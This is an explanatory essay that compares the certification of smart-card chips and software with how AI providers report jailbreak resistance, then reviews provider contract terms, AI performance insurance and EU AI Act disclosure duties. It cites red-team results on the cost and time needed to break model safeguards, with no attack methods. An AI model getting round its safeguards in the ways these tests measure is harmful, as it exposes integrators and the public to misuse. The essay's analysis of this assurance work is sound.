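One company usually makes a card's chip and another writes the software. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018) sets out the European certification bodies' method for evaluating the two together. A laboratory first evaluates the chip, which many card makers can then use. Each card maker's own product is then evaluated using the chip's certificate, so the whole chip evaluation doesn't have to be repeated.

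The method depends on giving each party the information it needs, and no more.

| What the chip's side provides | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Security target | What the chip protects and under which assumptions | Software developer, the product's laboratory and its certification body |
| User guidance | How the software must use the chip's protections | The same three, and the company that loads the software |
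| Evaluation report for composition | Attack paths the laboratory considered, test results and recommendations | The product's laboratory and its certification body |
| Certification report | The outcome of the chip's evaluation | Everyone involved |

The laboratory that tested the chip compiles the report for composition from its full, secret report. It has to include enough for the next laboratory to understand the attacks and how well the chip's defences worked, without revealing more of the chip maker's secrets than necessary. Even the software developer doesn't see the report for composition. AI providers have the same difficulty, because a detailed account of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish resemble the public certification report, and an integrator's testers would learn more from a confidential report.

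The software's security target must not conflict with the chip's assumptions, and the software can't rely on chip functions that the chip's evaluation left out. The developer also has to follow the certified guidance, because software has to configure or switch on some of the chip's protections. The guidance might require the program to check a PIN twice so that one electrical disturbance can't bypass the check. A developer who ignores an instruction has to explain why the product is still secure. The company that assembles the card has to prove that it used the certified version of the chip and the evaluated version of the software.

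Anthropic or OpenAI could write similar guidance for a model. It might require an integrator to attach an identifier for each user and not to train the model further, and state that the supplier's figure for the effort needed to break the model holds only if the integrator complies. GOV.UK Chat's team would then know which of its choices could invalidate that figure.

The chip's certificate doesn't automatically extend to the whole card, even when the software meets every condition. The laboratory evaluating the card accepts the chip's functional tests, but it has to analyse the whole card for weaknesses and confirm the analysis with its own attacks. The evaluators look for ways a sound chip and sound software can fail together. ENISA estimates that this work takes one to three person-months at the highest level.

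The Common Criteria also have a lighter method, in which evaluators combine two certified products and examine mainly how they interact. It can support a claim of resistance only up to enhanced-basic, so card makers that need a high rating use the composite method. An integrator that cites a supplier's jailbreak results and a filter company's results, without attacking the finished product, is closer to using the lighter method and should probably claim less resistance.

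The chip's results can also become too old to reuse. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) allows a laboratory to reuse the chip's report for composition for at most 18 months after the report's date. The laboratory evaluating the new product has to submit its own full results within that time. When several products are built on one another, the limit applies to the oldest report. Suppose the chip's report dates from January 2025, the report on an operating system built on that chip from June 2025, and a payment program's evaluators submit their results in September 2026. The operating system's report is 15 months old, but the chip's is 20 months old, so the payment program's evaluation can't rely on the chip's report. The limit applies to new evaluations, so cards already in use keep working.

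The certification body can demand a new assessment of the chip earlier if attack methods have changed substantially. SOG-IS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024), the template for the report, also requires laboratories that use it to report any weaknesses they find in the chip to its certification body. If fifty products use the same chip, that body can therefore learn from the testing of all fifty. The European Union has adopted the composite method in its certification scheme, and ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) lists an applicable version dated December 2025.

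### The same idea as a price and as a theorem

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, argued that developers of mass-market software neglected security because buyers couldn't measure it, so a safer product had no advantage in the market. He proposed a single measure, the cost to break into a system, which developers could keep estimating from the start of testing until they retired the product.

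A standing reward is one way to estimate the effort needed to break a product. If a company offers $50,000 for a working attack and nobody claims it for a year, then probably nobody who knew of the offer was both able to find an attack for much less and willing to sell it. The evidence is weaker if skilled attackers can earn more elsewhere or don't want to deal with the company.

Whether an attack pays also depends on how often the attacker can repeat it. Poll, in *Attacking smartcards*, university slides on card security, asks whether the attacker's effort exceeds the possible gain. If finding a method costs F, each use costs E and each target yields G, then an attack on n targets pays when

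F + nE < nG.

Suppose an attack on a bank card costs $100,000 to find and $300 to repeat, and a stolen card yields $500 on average. The thief needs more than 500 cards to make a profit. If the bank blocks stolen cards sooner and the average yield falls to $250, the thief loses money on every card. A jailbreak costs almost nothing to repeat, so even a small gain per use will repay the cost of finding it if the attacker can repeat it often enough.

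Cryptographers have a mathematical version called concrete security, which Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others developed in the 1990s. A cipher is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who computes for time t can break it with a probability above ε. The definition also fixes what counts as a break, such as telling which of two known messages somebody has encrypted. An attacker who simply tries keys at random, for example, has a chance of

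(keys tried) / 2¹²⁸

against a cipher with 128-bit keys. After 2⁸⁰ tries, the chance is about one in 280 trillion.

This resembles Littlewood's security function, since 1 − ε is the lowest chance of withstanding an attacker with budget t. But ε applies to the best possible attacker with that budget, whereas FAR.AI's figures are for a random search with one toolkit.

Concrete security also carries a bound from a component to the product that uses it. If a cipher works on blocks of 128 bits and is (t, ε)-secure, one standard way of encrypting long messages with it gives an attacker with almost the same budget an advantage of at most about

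2ε + q²/2¹²⁸

after q blocks. For 2⁴⁸ blocks, or about 4,500 terabytes, the second term is one in four billion. An engineer can use the formula to decide when to change the key. Its bounds rest on stated hardness assumptions because nobody has proved that practical ciphers are hard to break, so ε for the cipher itself comes from long experience of failed attacks.

### What an AI provider lacks

Cards and safes stay the same after certification, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic changed Sol and Fable 5 within weeks of release. Frequent updates let a provider repair a weakness in days, while ENISA gives three to five years as the usual life of a generation of cards. But each update can make an integrator's evidence obsolete. For smaller changes to cards, the chip's certification body assesses the change first, and the product's certification body then decides what follows for the card. An AI provider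 could similarly state, with each update, whether its earlier cost to break still holds and how it checked. Even without updates, the bound would go out of date, as FAR.AI's prices do, so an expiry date would help in either case.

A burglar has to visit each safe and a card thief needs each card, but a published jailbreak can be copied without effort. Physical products can also share a weakness that lets one method work on all of them. German safe makers once followed published construction rules, and ESSA points out that a burglar who knew how to open one such safe could open them all in a similar way. Card designers can avoid this by giving each card its own keys. An AI provider can't easily give each customer a different model, but it can make each use of a jailbreak take effort, with identity checks and bans that are hard to get around.

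Safe and card laboratories also agree on how to test. ENISA's document lists attacks that evaluators must at least consider, and a card maker can challenge a score before the certification body decides. FAR.AI, AISI and OpenAI each use their own attacks, budgets and definitions of success. Even if they agreed on a test, it could miss real attacks. ESSA describes machine tests that give the same result in every laboratory but miss what skilled burglars do, because a machine can't react to the product as it drills. FAR.AI's random search doesn't adapt either, so its results are easy to reproduce but it can miss what skilled attackers do. A common standard for AI would need both an automated test, to compare models, and skilled testers who adapt. It would also need frequent revision, since the safe and card industries still revise their standards.

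An integrator also can't measure a provider's response time by setting off an alarm. It would need to know how quickly the provider notices and fixes a new jailbreak, and how much an attacker can do in the meantime. Clymer and colleagues assume a repair within a month. A provider's estimate of the effort needed to break its safeguards would be much more useful if the provider also published its usual response times and let customers test them with a harmless report. This would help most with attacks that take weeks, or with the integrator's own losses that it can stop or reverse, such as fraudulent refunds. A bank can cancel a stolen card's keys before the thief uses them, but closing an attacker's account doesn't take back instructions the attacker has already read.

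## What service terms, insurance and EU law commit a provider to

An integrator that builds on a language model mostly has figures that the provider chose to publish, whereas a card maker that builds on a certified chip receives required documents and knows how far it can rely on them. If a provider's figure is wrong, the integrator's position depends on its contract, any insurance behind the product and, in the European Union, the AI Act, the main EU law on AI.

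### Contracts without a failure rate

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover companies that use Claude through the API. In them, Anthropic makes two warranties, or binding promises of fact: that it has the authority to sign, and that signing breaks none of its own corporate rules. It sells the service "as is" and does not warrant that Claude's answers are accurate, complete or error-free. The entire agreement consists of these terms, the usage policy, the price list and a few other named documents, which don't include system cards. Fable 5's fallback rate of under 5% and Anthropic's forecast of several days' resistance to expert attackers are therefore almost certainly not part of the contract.

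An integrator could still claim that a published figure misled it, but only under general law. A British customer on these terms contracts with Anthropic's Irish company, so it would argue its case under Irish law before a single arbitrator in Dublin.

Anthropic gives its paying customers one substantial protection, an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. If a third party claims that Claude's output infringes its copyright, Anthropic will usually defend the customer and pay the judgment, but it excludes some claims, such as those that arise when a customer puts into practice a patented invention contained in an output. It makes no such promise for an answer that defames somebody, gives the wrong tax deadline or helps a criminal. Outside the indemnities, each side's liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and lost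 profits are excluded. Suppose an integrator pays $60,000 a year and loses $400,000 of business after a jailbreak of its assistant makes the news. Even if it proved that Anthropic had broken the contract, it could recover nothing for the lost business and at most $60,000 for its direct losses.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement went a little further by warranting that the services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", defined as the documentation OpenAI gives the customer or makes publicly available. A system card is a public document about the model, so an integrator might argue that the warranty covers the rates in it.

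The argument is probably weak, because the harassment rate in the GPT-5.6 card, 8.6 per 100,000 turns, is OpenAI's forecast for ChatGPT. The card still reports that forecast accurately even if an integrator sees 50 per 100,000 among its own users. In the same agreement, OpenAI also refuses to guarantee that output will be accurate or that the service will meet the customer's requirements. It is even harder to bring attacks under the warranty, because the card describes how AISI broke the cybersecurity safeguards, so a model that an expert jailbreaks within hours is behaving as documented.

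The warranty also holds only when customers use the services "in accordance with this Agreement", and the agreement forbids customers from bypassing safety measures or permitting their users to do so. This is an assume-guarantee contract whose assumption excludes attackers. If a user jailbreaks the model, OpenAI can argue that the warranty no longer applies.

OpenAI has since replaced that version. The current agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from the current agreement that still excludes lost profits and other indirect damages. An integrator that wants to rely on the documentation warranty should check that its own contract includes it.

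### What the integrator promises in return

The providers' terms are more specific about attackers when they set out the customer's duties. Anthropic holds the customer responsible for all activity under its account and requires the customer's users to follow the usage policy. The customer must also decide whether an answer suits its purpose and warn users to check factual claims themselves.

In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI made the customer responsible for everyone who reached the model through the customer's application. The customer also had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to that application, and the 12-month cap didn't apply to indemnities. If a member of the public jailbroke a customer's help service and someone harmed as a result sued OpenAI, the customer could have had to pay the full cost. An integrator that wants its provider to bear the cost of successful attacks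 would be asking to reverse the standard arrangement.

A jailbreak can even remove the protection an integrator does have. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company indemnifies API customers whose output infringes someone's copyright, but not if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters, safety features or restrictions. A stranger who tricks a public assistant into reproducing a novel has arguably ignored a restriction. The integrator would then face the novelist's copyright claim without indemnity, even though it had tried to prevent the output. OpenAI also excludes trial versions of its services from any indemnity, and makes users of its agent features responsible for what the agents do.

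Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, sets more precise conditions. It defends customers against intellectual property claims over the models' output if they meet the requirements in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Customers must give the model standing instructions to avoid infringement. They must also test their product for copied material, deal with any serious problem and keep the report. If the product writes open-ended text or code, they must keep a jailbreak filter switched on. When a claim arrives, customers have to prove that they did all this. Microsoft gives six months' notice of new requirements for existing services.

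This is the closest the AI industry's standard terms come to the guidance supplied with a smart card chip. The integrator can check each item on the list and knows which protection it loses by skipping one. But the protection covers only intellectual property. Microsoft doesn't promise that the filter will withstand any particular amount of effort to bypass it, and if the filter fails, it doesn't pay the customer for the failure itself.

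Other terms put duties on integrators without offering a matching protection. An older version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required them to watch for fraudulent users, limit the model's inputs and outputs, and test their applications thoroughly. An older version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbade developers from bypassing the built-in safety features. For information about attacks, Microsoft (2023) committed to referring Azure customers to whatever red-team results OpenAI publishes, but this doesn't make anyone answerable for those results.

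### Failure rates with an insurer behind them

Some sellers of AI promise a failure rate, and an insurer pays if they miss it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), says it pioneered this kind of cover in 2018 and sells it under the name aiSure. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two versions. In one, the seller of an AI product guarantees its performance to customers and insures itself against the penalties it would owe. In the other, a company insures itself against failures of the AI it uses. Munich Re gives the example of a bank that wants to replace property valuers with its own models. Professional indemnity insurance covered the valuers' mistakes but does not cover the models'.

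The guaranteed metric depends on the task. The notes to an episode of the podcast Data Science Conversations list a 100% accuracy guarantee for a system that finds faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for one that prevents credit card fraud. The 100% guarantee presumably means that the seller pays for every mistake, since no insurer would expect a system to make none. A buyer can't judge the 99.9% guarantee without knowing how accuracy is defined. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, a system that approved every payment would be 99.9% accurate.

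In February 2026 the specialist insurer Mosaic began offering aiSure cover to AI developers and vendors, with a limit of 15 million euros or dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*, the policy has automatic "parametric-style" triggers, so it pays when measured accuracy falls below a target agreed in advance. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the target separately for each risk, based on the particular model and the guarantee its seller has given.

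An invented example shows what the insurer is taking on. A seller guarantees that its model will get at most 2% of a customer's decisions wrong and promises $150 for each error above that. In tests the model got 1.8% wrong. If the customer makes 100,000 decisions a year and the errors are independent, the expected number is 1,800, and chance moves it by only about 42 either way. The probability of passing 2,000 by bad luck is below one in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the cases are of a new kind, on which the model errs 10% of the time. The overall rate becomes

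0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.62%,

or 2,620 errors, and the seller owes 620 × $150 = $93,000.

So the insurer mainly covers the risk that the customer's inputs stop resembling the test data. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society slides, this can happen because the mix of inputs changes, as in the example, or because the right answer for the same input changes, as when house prices fall. A performance guarantee of this kind is much more useful to an integrator than a published rate, because it can apply to the customer's own cases and still pay when those cases change, unless the policy excludes the change.

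The cover mostly excludes deliberate attacks. Munich Re describes the risk as performance failures "that aren't caused by malicious attacks", and Mosaic's policy doesn't cover cyberattacks either. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* explains that data breaches, outages and negligent deployment remain covered by the cyber and professional liability policies that companies already buy. An insurer with an automatic trigger also needs a way to tell which errors attackers caused, because the error rate alone doesn't show this.

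Insurers have a good reason to treat ordinary errors and attacks differently. Munich Re says that its cover suits events that are frequent and not very severe. An insurer with a hundred clients can absorb their ordinary errors, which largely average out. But if all the clients build on one language model and somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, they could all claim in the same week.

The fraud guarantee is an exception, since card thieves are attackers who change their methods. It probably works because banks see fraud every day and the loss on each card is small, so an insurer has plenty of data on past losses. The same approach might cover an integrator whose users try to trick an assistant into giving small refunds. It can't cover help with a weapon of mass destruction, because there is no record of frequent small losses from such help.

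Some newer insurance takes attacks into account in its price. AIUC, an American start-up, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Independent auditors test an agent by trying to make it fail, leak data or act dangerously, and the price of the insurance reflects the result (Fortune (2025)). Its founder, Kvist, compares this to the discount a driver gets for airbags. The insurance pays when an agent causes harm, whether or not the agent has exceeded a set failure rate. Fortune's examples are a sales agent that accidentally exposes personal data and an assistant that misquotes tax information, an error that would also worry a government help service. Both are accidents, so a buyer would need to read the policy to learn whether it also covers harm that somebody provokes on purpose.

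### What the AI Act makes a provider tell integrators

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT-5.6, separately from the systems that integrators build on them. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required a model's provider to give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and meet their own duties under the Act. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

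Annex XII lists the minimum information that providers must give integrators, including the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input format and maximum input size, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include failure rates or attack results. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, Annex XI requires evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, but providers must give these to the EU's AI Office and national authorities when they ask. Regulators therefore have a right to evidence on both parts of the guarantee, but integrators don't.

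An integrator can reply that Annex XII sets only a minimum, and that how easily attackers can break a model is one of its limitations. The provider can answer that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets, and that a detailed account of successful attacks would help the next attacker. Both arguments have merit, so a reasonable compromise would be for the provider to disclose how many hours testers needed to break the model and what access they had, but not their methods.

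An integrator that gets too little information from a model provider can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine wouldn't compensate the integrator, but the threat of one might get the provider to supply the information.

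Integrators have a stronger claim if they build what the Act calls a high-risk system, such as software that helps officials decide who gets a benefit. Article 25 requires the maker of such a system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. General-purpose models count as components, and the duty covers even open-source ones. The article doesn't set a rate or a cost to break, so the parties have to negotiate these, and a provider that doesn't want to negotiate could forbid high-risk uses in its usage policy.

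The maker needs the help because Articles 13 and 15 require it to give something close to a two-part guarantee. Its instructions must state the system's accuracy and the robustness and cybersecurity it tested the system for, and the system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. A company that bought a model "as is" would struggle to write those instructions without its supplier's results.

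These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. GOV.UK Chat, which serves Britain and only gives information, wouldn't be high-risk in any case.

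### Safeguard tests under the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. They must test whether their safeguards work as planned, how far somebody could get around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. They must give qualified testers adequate time and access, and normally must also bring in independent outside evaluators. These requirements cover much of what FAR.AI and AISI measure, but the Code doesn't specify how many hours or dollars of attack effort safeguards must withstand.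 Each company writes its own framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable, giving its reasons.

The signatory sends the results to the AI Office in a report on the model, but integrators normally see much less. It publishes a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The published system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic contain more than such a summary would need to include.

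The transparency chapter may be more useful in practice to an integrator. Signatories promise to answer integrators' requests for further information needed to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. An integrator could ask when the provider last tested the safeguards, whether the result applies to the current version and how long the testers took. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break in FAR.AI's tests, hasn't signed the chapter. Its customers can't invoke the promise, although Article 53 still applies to the company.

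### Who can rely on each figure

| Part of the guarantee | Where it appears | Who can rely on it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-use rate published by a model provider | System cards and launch posts | Probably nobody under standard terms, though an OpenAI customer might try a documentation warranty | The integrator bears the loss, and any damages stop at 12 months' fees |
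| Ordinary-use rate in an insured performance guarantee | The contract between the seller and its customer | That customer | The seller pays the agreed compensation and claims it back from the insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Cost to break | System cards and outside tests, such as those of FAR.AI and AISI | Nobody by contract, though the AI Office can demand the test results for the most capable models | The integrator bears the loss, unless its own cyber policy pays, and may owe the provider an indemnity |
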